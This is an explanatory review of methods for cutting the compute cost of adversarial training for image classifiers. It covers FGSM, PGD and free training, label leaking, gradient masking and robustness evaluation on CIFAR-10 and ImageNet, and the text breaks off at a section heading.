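# Reducing the cost of adversarial training

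## What adversarial training does and why it costs so much

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to give the right answer even when someone has tampered slightly with its input. During training, a program repeatedly takes an image, searches for a small change that makes the network misclassify it, and trains the network on the changed image with the original, correct label. Researchers first described deep networks' weakness to such changes in 2013 and have since proposed many other defences. Stronger attacks later defeated most of them, but adversarial training has held up comparatively well. However, it usually takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, according to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019).

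Much of the research on the compute requirements of adversarial training uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

### The objective

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model gets it wrong. For images, the limit is usually a perturbation budget, written ε, which caps the change to each pixel value. For CIFAR-10, ε is typically 8/255, so every pixel value can change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

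The budget is supposed to be small enough that a person still sees the same thing, and at 8/255 this is mostly true. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a small human study on images built to fool its best network, and estimates that about 10% of them no longer fit their original label. A perfect score at this budget is therefore probably not a sensible goal.

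Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, f the network and θ the network's weights. The perturbation δ is a grid of numbers added to the image, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute value in that grid, so the condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no pixel changes by more than ε. The loss ℓ is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and E is the average over the data. In the inner maximization, an attacker looks for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimization, the trainer chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. When ε is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

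The formula is appealing because if the maximum loss within the budget is low enough, no permitted attack works, whatever method the attacker uses. But nobody can compute that maximum for a network of useful size, so training has to approximate it. The maximum has no closed form, as Johnson and Rim (2026) point out in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, and the loss rises and falls irregularly as δ varies.

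### Two attacks

The cheapest common approximation is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

The gradient with respect to the image, written ∇ₓ, contains one number per pixel value, which measures how fast the loss rises as that value increases. The sign function reduces each number to its sign, +1 or −1. FGSM therefore moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

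FGSM would solve the inner problem exactly if the loss were a linear function of the image throughout the budget. The total rise in loss would then be the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient entry, which is largest when every pixel moves to the limit in the direction of that entry's sign. In real networks the loss is not linear, and the further it departs from linear within the budget, the worse the single step does.

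Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and looks again after each one:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x + δ), y)), −ε, ε)

The attack starts from a random δ inside the budget and applies this rule K times, so it is called PGD-K. The step size α is smaller than ε, and the clip operation moves any entry outside the budget back to its edge. Programs also keep the pixels within the valid range. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Seven steps could cover 14/255 in a straight line, so the attack can reach the edge and still change direction.

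PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, but experiments suggest that it comes close. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images and found that the runs ended at many different places with very similar losses. Gradient-based search may still have missed isolated points with much higher losses.

Once the attack has produced δ, the trainer computes the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the weights and updates them as usual. Danskin's theorem justifies this step: for smooth functions, the gradient at the inner maximum can be used to reduce the worst-case loss. Its conditions do not strictly hold here, because common network layers are not smooth everywhere and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless reported that the adversarial loss fell steadily. The justification still depends on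 δ being near the maximum, and a weak attack may not find such a δ.

### Counting the passes

Adversarial training takes so much computation because each attack has to be computed against the current network. The attack on an image depends on the network's gradient, which changes with every weight update. A perturbation computed before an update may still raise the loss, but it is not guaranteed to be close to the new maximum. The standard method therefore discards it and starts from a new random point when the same image comes up in the next epoch (one full run through the training data).

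The steps within a single attack also have to run one after another. Each gradient after the first is computed at the point the previous step reached, so adding processors doesn't allow the steps to run at the same time.

Training compute can be counted in passes. One pass runs a batch of images forward through the network to get the loss, then backward to get gradients. Ordinary training needs one pass per batch. Adversarial training needs one pass for each attack step and another for the weight update, so an update with a K-step attack takes K + 1 passes. Shafahi and colleagues give the same rule.

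A concrete case shows the scale. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, trained on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 and, for their runs with one attack step, usually for 30 epochs. Dividing 50,000 images into batches of 128 gives 391 batches, the last one partly full, and 391 × 30 is 11,730 weight updates. The same number of updates costs very different amounts of computation depending on the attack:

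| Attack steps (K) | Passes per update (K + 1) | Passes in 30 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary training) | 1 | 11,730 |
| 1 | 2 | 23,460 |
| 7 | 8 | 93,840 |
| 10 | 11 | 129,030 |

Reducing the attack from ten steps to one would save 105,570 passes, about 82% of the total. Most researchers working on more efficient adversarial training are trying to achieve all or part of that reduction.

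### Why the clock disagrees with the count

Measured training times are only roughly proportional to the number of passes. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues recorded 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 for training with PGD-7, a ratio of 6.9, compared with 8 from counting passes. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, timed many methods in the same codebase. Training with one attack step from a random start took 1,902 seconds, and PGD training took 6,954, or 3.7 times as long. Counting passes would give a ratio of 4 for a seven-step attack and 5.5 for a ten-step one.

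Adversarial training with ten attack steps runs 11 forward and backward passes for every one in ordinary training, but it can take less than 11 times the compute because an attack step can skip some of the work. In an ordinary update, the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, because it computes gradients for the weights as well as for the signals passing between layers. An attack step doesn't need the weight gradients. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that if the program skips them, the backward pass takes only about as much compute as the forward pass. An attack step then takes as much compute as two forward passes, and an ordinary update as much as three. Ten attack steps and an update therefore take as much as 23 forward passes, or about 7.7 times the compute of an ordinary update.

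Their own training loop took as much computation as 27 forward runs, nine times that of ordinary training. It used a loss called TRADES, which compares the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images, so the network has to process both. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) found that this extra processing matters less as the attack gets longer, with TRADES multiplying the computation per epoch by 1.3 for one attack step but only by 1.08 for ten.

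Not every program skips the weight gradients during attack steps. Wong and colleagues measured 13.1 seconds per epoch for a method that makes a single pass per batch, 25.4 with one attack step, and 104.9 with seven. The last two times are 1.9 and 8.0 times the first, almost exactly what the simple count of passes predicts, which would make sense if their attack steps computed the weight gradients and discarded them.

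Some of the work in training, such as loading images and updating weights, also stays the same however long the attack is. Figures from Johnson and Rim give an idea of how much work this is. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, they replace the attack with a penalty computed from forward passes alone. They equate this method to 2.8 PGD steps per epoch and report an 8.7-fold reduction against 40-step training. The step counts alone would imply a 14-fold reduction, so the two figures are consistent only if each epoch also includes fixed work equal to about two attack steps.

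Differences in hardware, network and number format can affect training time more than the choice of attack does. When Wong and colleagues ran the original PGD-7 code of Mądry and colleagues on their own machine, an epoch took 1,456 seconds. Their own version, which also took seven attack steps but used a different network and lower-precision arithmetic, needed 105 seconds. Training times from different papers are therefore weak evidence about which attack is faster, and times from one codebase on one machine are much better evidence.

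### What can be cut

Adding computation improves robust accuracy only slowly. Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 CIFAR-10 models and fitted a curve to the best result at each level of computation. Robust accuracy grew as computation to the power 0.01, so ten times the computation would multiply it by about 1.02. Bartoldson and colleagues reached a higher robust accuracy, 74%, with a run that used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and 300 million synthetic images. They estimated that reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ operations, and concluded that the field needs more efficient training algorithms and better architectures.

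Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning*, broke the running time into a product of passes per example, number of examples and number of epochs. Adding the price of a pass, and allowing for the possibility of attacking only some of the examples, gives a slightly fuller version:

cost ≈ epochs × batches per epoch × (1 + ρK) × price of one pass

The attacked fraction, ρ, is the share of training examples for which the program computes an attack. In standard adversarial training, ρ = 1, so the expression reduces to K + 1.

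Because the factors multiply, reductions in several of them compound. The number of attack steps K has received the most attention, since a ten-step attack accounts for ten of every eleven passes. Lowering ρ reduces the same term, provided the program packs the attacked images into full batches. Kaufmann and colleagues removed images from training altogether and found that training time fell roughly in line with the amount of data. Keeping half of CIFAR-10 shortened a run from about 30 minutes to about 18.

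The number of epochs can matter more than either. The original recipe of Mądry and colleagues ran for 205 epochs. Wong and colleagues reached 45% robust accuracy with PGD-7 training in 10 epochs, without weakening the attack, by using a learning rate that rises and then falls over the run. Lower-precision arithmetic, smaller images or a smaller network reduce the compute needed for each pass, but they help ordinary training just as much.

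Cutting K is the riskiest of these ways to reduce computation because a shorter attack solves the inner problem less well, and the damage may go unnoticed without proper testing. Using fewer epochs or fewer images leaves the inner problem unchanged.

### Testing for robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. For most networks, nobody can check every perturbation, so papers report the share classified correctly under a named attack. This figure is an upper limit on robust accuracy, so a better attack can lower it but not raise it.

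Wong and colleagues measured the gap for one small MNIST network with exact verification. At a budget of 0.1 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), the network classified 97.66% of images correctly under their PGD attack, but verification showed that only 96.7% were robust to every perturbation within that budget. At a budget of 0.3, the verification problem was too large to solve in reasonable time.

A network's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD-7 that classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Testers also restart PGD from several random points and count an image as robust only if every run fails. On MNIST, using 20 restarts instead of one lowered accuracy under a 40-step attack from 93.2% to 90.4%.

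Even long PGD attacks can fail to find adversarial examples that exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced such failures to the fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. The problem with the loss is easy to reproduce by multiplying a network's raw output scores by a large constant. The network makes the same decisions as before, but with such confidence that the computed gradient rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, although the adversarial examples are still there. This is one form of gradient masking, in which gradients no longer lead attacks to existing adversarial examples.

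Croce and Hein's AutoAttack has become the standard test of robustness. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision; and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models without random components, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight.

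AutoAttack is too slow to run throughout training, so Debenedetti and colleagues monitored their models with PGD-40 on part of the test set and kept AutoAttack for the final score. The faster test usually overestimates robustness, by an amount that varies with the training method. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results, the single-step method SSAT scored 51.5% under PGD-50 but 38.3% under AutoAttack. The drop was much smaller for PGD training with averaged weights, from 54.2% to 50.5%.

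The test attack has to be stronger than the training attack because a network can learn to classify the points the training attack reaches correctly but misclassify others within the perturbation budget. Testing with the same attack would miss these errors. When Wong and colleagues trained a network with FGSM started from the unaltered image, it classified 85.18% of clean images correctly, but 0.00% under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. This failure, in which a network suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to stronger attacks during training, is called catastrophic overfitting.

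Accuracy on FGSM images does not reveal that a network has collapsed. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a collapsed network can score higher on FGSM images than on clean ones. The paper tested a collapsed network, trained at a budget of 8/255, with FGSM steps of different lengths. Accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, even though the shorter step changes the image less and in the same direction.

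## 2014–2018: single-step training fails and multi-step training replaces it

The first form of adversarial training fast enough for regular use used a single attack step. Earlier experiments had searched for adversarial examples with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimization routine that was too slow to run inside a training loop. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced L-BFGS with FGSM and argued that one step might be enough.

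### Training on FGSM examples

They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Suppose a linear model multiplies the n pixel values of an image by weights whose average magnitude is m, then adds the results. Raising each pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowering each pixel with a negative weight by ε increases the output by εmn. This effect grows with n even though no pixel changes by more than ε, so many invisible changes can add up to a large one. Designers keep common network layers close to linear to make them easier to train. If whole networks are also nearly linear within the budget, training on FGSM examples is nearly the same as training on the worst case.

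Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images, and recomputed the perturbations as the network's weights changed. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left that error rate at 86% to 90%, so the direction of the perturbation mattered. The error rate on clean images also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to an average of 0.78% with a larger network and a better stopping rule. Goodfellow and colleagues presented adversarial training largely as a way to reduce overfitting, and tested the trained network's resistance only with FGSM.

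The paper's adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of FGSM images computed on the original, undefended network, a slightly higher rate than for images computed on the trained network itself. This looks odd in hindsight, because an attacker who has a network's weights should do better than one who has to work from a different network.

### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied single-step training to ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained Inception v3, a standard image classifier, on 50 machines and replaced half of each batch with adversarial images. They chose each image's budget at random, up to 16/255, because networks trained at one fixed budget became robust only to that budget.

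When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with FGSM, it correctly classified 76.6% of clean images but 86.2% to 88.7% of FGSM images, depending on the perturbation budget. The attack was making the images easier to classify, an effect they called label leaking.

FGSM uses the gradient of the loss for the correct label, so the perturbation depends on that label. For example, a linear model might tell 3s from 7s with a single weight vector w, where the label y is +1 for 3s and −1 for 7s. The loss gradient then always points along −y·w, so FGSM adds −ε·sign(w) to every 3 and +ε·sign(w) to every 7. Anyone who knows w can read the label from the perturbation alone. A linear model cannot make use of this, but a deep network might. FGSM perturbations for a deep network vary more from image to image, but Kurakin and colleagues thought them simple and predictable enough for the network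 to recognize. The network could then lower its training loss by detecting the attack's pattern, without becoming any harder to fool.

Label leaking disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label. In one such attack, the single step moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. A network trained and tested with this attack scored 77.3% on clean images and 72% to 73% on attacked ones. Label leaking also disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the MNIST network from 2014 and found that it leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000, too few to notice among its ordinary errors.

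They therefore advised against measuring robustness with FGSM or any other attack that uses the true label, since a network might score well by inferring the label from the perturbation. Testers could use the network's predicted label instead. Training with predicted labels worked badly, giving 40.0% accuracy on FGSM images at 16/255, compared with 36.7% without adversarial training. For training, they recommended a step towards a random class or the least likely one.

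Leaked labels may not be the whole explanation. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with steps towards the least likely class, so the training attack never used the true label. The network still scored higher on FGSM images at 16/255 (95.2%) than on clean ones (92.3%). In a smaller network trained the same way, they compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradient further along the attack's path. Between about 1/255 and 3/255 the two were slightly negatively correlated, so going further in the original direction lowered the loss. But with only ten classes, the least likely class probably gives some information about the true one, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

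Even with the changed label, single-step training gave almost no protection against multi-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues' network, trained with steps towards the least likely class, scored 73.9% against the same single-step attack at 16/255. Against a multi-step version it scored 1.5%, hardly better than the 0.7% of an ordinary network. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step examples, but this gave no robustness and reduced clean accuracy considerably. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

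They were encouraged, however, that multi-step examples rarely transferred, meaning that examples made on one network seldom fooled another. At 16/255, only 9% to 15% of successful multi-step examples aimed at the least likely class transferred, compared with 47% to 59% of FGSM examples. An attacker without the network's weights would therefore have to rely on single-step attacks, which the network seemed to resist.

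### Two ways to get a low training loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that this optimism was misplaced. Single-step training minimizes

E [ ℓ(f(x + δ_FGSM), y) ]

and δ_FGSM depends on the gradient of the network in training. Changing the weights therefore changes both how the network responds to the attack and how good the attack is. A flexible enough network can reach a low value in two quite different ways:

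robust: ℓ(f(x + δ_FGSM), y) ≈ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ≈ 0

degenerate: ℓ(f(x + δ_FGSM), y) ≪ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ), y)

The training loss does not distinguish the robust solution, where no permitted perturbation does much harm, from the degenerate one, where harmful perturbations exist but the gradient at the clean image does not lead to them.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. A single step reached on average 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack found on an ordinary Inception v3 network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The average cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02, so the two attacks pointed in almost unrelated directions. The average gradient was larger than before (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss had not simply become flat. Plots of the loss showed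 sharp curvature close to the image, where the gradient was a poor predictor of the loss further away. Judging by these figures, even the ordinary network was far from linear over a budget of 16/256.

Label leaking cannot explain these results, because the training attack did not use the true label. Tramèr and colleagues also avoided the true label on MNIST, computing FGSM with the predicted label instead. The share of the maximum loss that FGSM reached still fell in all five network designs, and in two of them it fell to 0%. The highest remaining share was 16%, down from 49%, in a network without convolutions that was already close to linear.

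The adversarially trained ImageNet network was also fooled more often by examples transferred from another network than by its own. Single-step examples computed on the network itself caused errors on 26.6% of images, while examples transferred from an undefended Inception v4 caused errors on 36.3%. An ordinary Inception v3 showed the expected order, with 69.6% for its own examples and 43.8% for those from Inception v4. Perturbations made on the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other networks. Training had therefore weakened the attack itself, whereas in ordinary overfitting a network learns to resist a particular attack that still works on others.

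This is a case of gradient masking. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) notes that masking can be unintentional, and nobody designed single-step training to produce it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists several warning signs, including that one-step attacks may beat multi-step ones, attacks without access to the weights may beat attacks with it, and random search may find adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. These results would be surprising if the gradients were useful. Attacks without access to the weights did beat attacks with it on the single-step ImageNet network. But long gradient attacks still cut the network's accuracy to 1.5%, so its gradients misled mainly attacks that took very few steps from the clean image.

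### A random start and borrowed examples

If the curvature is concentrated close to the image, an attack can avoid it by computing the gradient elsewhere. Tramèr and colleagues moved every pixel up or down at random by half the budget, then used the other half for one gradient step. Against the adversarially trained ImageNet network, this raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps with no random move produced an error rate of only 58.3%, so a random first step helped the attacker more than a step along the gradient at the clean image.

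They introduced the random start mainly as an attack, but also tried training with it on MNIST. The resulting network classified more than 90% of images correctly under the attack it had trained on, but only 18.0% under PGD-20. Single-step training with a less restricted random start did work in 2020.

Tramèr and colleagues' main remedy was ensemble adversarial training, which alternates the source of the adversarial examples between the network in training and one or more fixed, already trained networks. The network in training cannot weaken examples made on the fixed networks. The method can also take less computation than ordinary single-step training, because the examples from fixed networks do not change and can be computed in advance. With three fixed networks, for example, only one batch in four needs a fresh attack. In their own runs, however, they did not precompute the examples,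 and training took 280 epochs, compared with 187 for the earlier single-step network.

Ensemble training helped against attackers without access to the model's weights. Inception v3's worst error rate across 20 transferred attacks was 51.2% with ordinary training, 40.8% with single-step training and 33.4% with ensemble training. Ensemble training also raised clean error from 22.0% to 24.2%. A larger ensemble-trained network came first among 70 submissions in the opening round of a 2017 competition on adversarial defences.

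Ensemble training was about as weak as single-step training against an attacker who had the network's weights. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) measured 1.3% accuracy under their strongest such attack. They also found a stronger transferred attack, using examples made on a network trained against multi-step attacks. It reduced the ensemble-trained network's accuracy from 66.6% to 47.1%. Earlier tests had used examples that were easier to resist, and Kannan and colleagues concluded that ImageNet defences needed full multi-step training.

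### Training on the worst case

Mądry and colleagues had already replaced the single step with PGD from a random start on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained only on the attacked images and used wider networks. They justified updating the weights at the attacked image with Danskin's theorem, which shows why the quality of the attack matters.

Write φ(θ) for the highest loss that any permitted perturbation causes on one image. If the loss is smooth in the weights and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

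∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ ℓ(f(x + δ*), y)

The best perturbation δ* changes with the weights, but this change does not affect the gradient at the current weights, so the trainer can treat δ* as fixed when computing it.

If several perturbations tie for the maximum, φ rises as fast as the loss that rises fastest among them, so a step that lowers the loss on one may still increase φ by raising the loss on another. Mądry and colleagues' corollary, which applies to any maximizer, is too strong in this case. For example, |θ| is the larger of θ and −θ. These tie at θ = 0, and no step from there makes |θ| smaller.

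In practice PGD finds local maxima. Mądry and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to a smaller part of the budget, within which the attack's result is the maximum. Training then makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. An FGSM example may not be even a local maximum, which makes possible the degenerate solution that Tramèr and colleagues described.

In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few PGD steps, which is why seven steps could be enough for CIFAR-10. The argument would have little practical use if finding a good maximum took hundreds of steps.

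Their comparison of training methods on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, shows how much accuracy depends on the attack used in training. The wide network has layers ten times as wide as the simple one. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | Ordinary | 92.7 | 27.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Simple | FGSM | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
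| Simple | PGD-7 | 79.4 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 43.7 |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wide | PGD-7 | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

Under PGD, the FGSM-trained networks did worse than networks with no adversarial training. They also scored higher on FGSM images than on clean ones, which Mądry and colleagues attributed to label leaking. The wide FGSM-trained network still scored 95.0% when a small random move was added before the FGSM step, so the random start that had sharply lowered accuracy on ImageNet was not a reliable test of robustness. These results are for finished networks, so they don't show whether the networks lost their robustness suddenly or never had it.

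PGD training also helped against transferred attacks. The wide network trained with PGD correctly classified 86.0% of PGD examples made on an ordinary wide network, compared with 56.5% for the one trained with FGSM.

Mądry and colleagues observed that when the perturbation budget is small, the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same adversarial examples as PGD. PGD training needed large networks. Very small networks trained with PGD assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. Robustness could therefore require more computation both because training took more passes and because each pass used a larger network.

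It is not entirely clear why multi-step training worked here after failing for Kurakin and colleagues. Kannan and colleagues pointed to the random start, which the earlier multi-step attack lacked. The datasets and networks also differed.

### What it cost

Shafahi and colleagues reported that training Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with PGD-7 took about four days on one Titan X graphics processor (GPU). ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and each is much larger.

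*Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?*, a paper from October 2018, roughly estimated that PGD training on ImageNet would take more than 1,500 days on a single TITAN GPU. The estimate started from the about 9 million adversarial images used to train the CIFAR-10 network and assumed that ImageNet would need at least 100 times the work. Attacking the ImageNet test images once, with ten steps, took two hours. The researchers decided not to train a PGD network for comparison.

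Laboratories with many GPUs could run multi-step training on ImageNet. Kannan and colleagues trained a network with PGD on 53 machines, including three backups, each with one P100 GPU. Training took about six days, or 318 GPU-days. Under the strongest attack they tried that had access to the network's weights, accuracy was only 3.9%, compared with 1.5% for single-step training. Adding a penalty that pushed the network to give similar outputs for the clean and attacked versions of an image raised this to 27.9%, but they tested only attacks of at most ten steps.

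Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, did much better with more computation per update. They used 30 attack steps and trained on 128 V100 GPUs, a newer and faster type. Training took about 38 hours for a 101-layer network and 52 hours for a 152-layer one, or roughly 203 and 277 GPU-days. The 101-layer network reached 49.7% accuracy under a ten-step attack at a budget of 16/256. The 152-layer network, with extra layers designed to remove noise from its internal signals, reached 55.7% under the same attack and 42.6% under a 2,000-step attack. In all these ImageNet tests, the attacker had to make the network choose a particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any error.

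Besides using a longer attack, Xie and colleagues trained on attacked images alone, whereas Kannan and colleagues mixed in clean ones. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) later compared such strategies on ImageNet and found signs that including clean images weakens robustness to attacks with many steps. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from leaving out clean images, which required no extra computation. The 30-step attack still made training take about 30 times as much computation as usual, and Shafahi and colleagues wrote in 2019 that only laboratories with hundreds of GPUs had been able to train this way on ImageNet.

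## 2019: reusing gradients to shorten the inner loop

Training on multi-step attacks made networks robust, but each attack step needed its own pass through the network. In 2019, three groups cut the number of passes by reusing gradients or perturbations that training had already computed, and a fourth questioned whether early training needs a strong attack. Reused gradients and perturbations are slightly out of date, so how well they work depends on how quickly the network changes and how sharply the loss curves around an image.

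### One backward pass for two updates

A backward pass can produce gradients for both the weights and the image. PGD training uses only the image gradient during the attack and only the weight gradient in the update. Shafahi and colleagues used both, in a method they called "free" adversarial training:

```
1  for each of N/m epochs:
2    for each batch (x, y):
3      repeat m times:
4        g_θ, g_x ← gradients of ℓ(f(x + δ), y)
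5        θ ← θ − τ · g_θ
6        δ ← clip(δ + ε · sign(g_x), −ε, ε)
```

N is the number of epochs in the ordinary schedule, and τ is the learning rate. The perturbation δ starts at zero. Line 4 runs one forward and one backward pass on the perturbed batch and keeps the gradients for both the weights and the input. Line 5 is an ordinary weight update, and line 6 is an attack step whose size equals the full perturbation budget.

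One pass per batch would allow only one attack step, so line 3 trains on each batch m times in a row, each time using the perturbation built up so far. Line 1 divides the number of epochs by m to keep the number of weight updates the same. With m = 8, a 205-epoch schedule becomes about 26 epochs. The program doesn't reset δ between batches, so new images start with the perturbation made for the previous ones.

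PGD computes all its steps against the same weights, but free training updates the weights after every step, so line 6 uses a gradient from before the latest update. This should approximate PGD poorly when the learning rate is high enough for one update to change the image gradient substantially. The attack also takes fewer than m steps on the current images. In the first replay, the network trains on a perturbation made for other images. The perturbation includes one step computed for the current images in the second replay and m − 1 in the last, so the average is 3.5 steps when m = 8.

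Using one pass for both the attack and the weight update also restricts how batch normalization layers can run during the attack. These layers rescale the signals inside a network, using statistics of the current batch in training and stored averages in testing. A separate attack pass can use the stored averages, but a shared pass must also produce the gradients for the weight update. Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Fast AdvProp*, reused gradients this way to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and found that attacking with stored averages made training unstable. Using batch statistics fixed the instability but let information leak between images in the same batch, so they also had to shuffle images between batch normalization groups.

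### What free training achieved

Shafahi and colleagues tested free training on CIFAR-10 with a wide 32-layer network and a perturbation budget of 8/255. With m = 8, it produced a network about as robust as PGD-7 training did, in about a seventh of the time.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-20, 10 restarts | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45 | 33.92 | 33.41 | 816 |
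| Free, m = 4 | 87.83 | 41.15 | 40.73 | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96 | 46.82 | 46.33 | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94 | 46.31 | 45.94 | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25 | 45.84 | 45.53 | 5,418 |

Five runs with m = 8 gave nearly identical results. AutoAttack dates from 2020, so the 2019 papers did not report scores against it, and the true robust accuracy of their methods is probably lower than these figures.

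Clean accuracy fell steadily as m grew. Some loss is normal in adversarial training, but replaying batches could add to it, since the network may forget other images while it trains repeatedly on the same batch. To check, Shafahi and colleagues trained networks with replay but no attack. Accuracy dropped drastically for large m, but at m = 16 it was still higher than the clean accuracy of networks trained with PGD-7.

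On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, free training with m = 8 was more accurate than PGD-7 both on clean images (62.13% against 59.87%) and under PGD-20 (25.88% against 22.76%). It took 780 minutes instead of 5,157. *Train simultaneously, generalize better* (2020) offers a possible reason why the cruder attack gave a better network. In some nested problems of this kind, updating both sides together leads to better results on new data than solving the inner problem fully each time. The theory assumes a much simpler inner problem than the one in adversarial training, although experiments on harder problems were consistent with it.

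The ImageNet results were more mixed. At a budget of 2/255, free training of a 50-layer network with m = 4 gave 64.4% clean accuracy and 43.4% accuracy under PGD-50, while ordinary training gave 76.0% clean accuracy. Increasing the number of replays to m = 8 lowered free training's clean accuracy to 58.1% and its PGD-50 accuracy to 40.0%. Any wrong class counted as a successful attack, whereas the earlier ImageNet tests required the attacker to produce a chosen one. Training took less than 50 hours on four P100 GPUs, which made robust ImageNet training feasible on a single workstation.

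Shafahi and colleagues also compared free training with PGD-2 on ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255. Free training took 3,016 minutes and reached 31.9% accuracy under PGD-50, while PGD-2 took 10,435 minutes and reached 36.4%. Free training's clean accuracy was also about four points lower. Using a 152-layer network almost closed the gap in robustness, but training took about 2.4 times as long as with the 50-layer network, which reduced the time saved over PGD-2 from 71% to about 30%.

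Another weakness of free training is its step size. Each entry of δ starts at zero and moves by exactly ε before clipping, so it can only be −ε, 0 or +ε. Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020), in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, made a similar objection and reported a severe failure on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. Their free-trained network classified 95.94% of images correctly under FGSM but only 1.56% under a 40-step attack, much like the single-step networks of 2014–2018. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 38.7% under a 20-step attack, eight points lower than that of a network trained with a multi-step attack.

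This was their own reimplementation, and other groups that ran the original code on CIFAR-10 got results close to those of Shafahi and colleagues. The MNIST failure still makes sense, because full-length steps are least reliable when the budget is large and the loss is nonlinear within it. Tests in July 2020 showed free training failing at larger budgets on colour images too.

### Holding most of the gradient fixed

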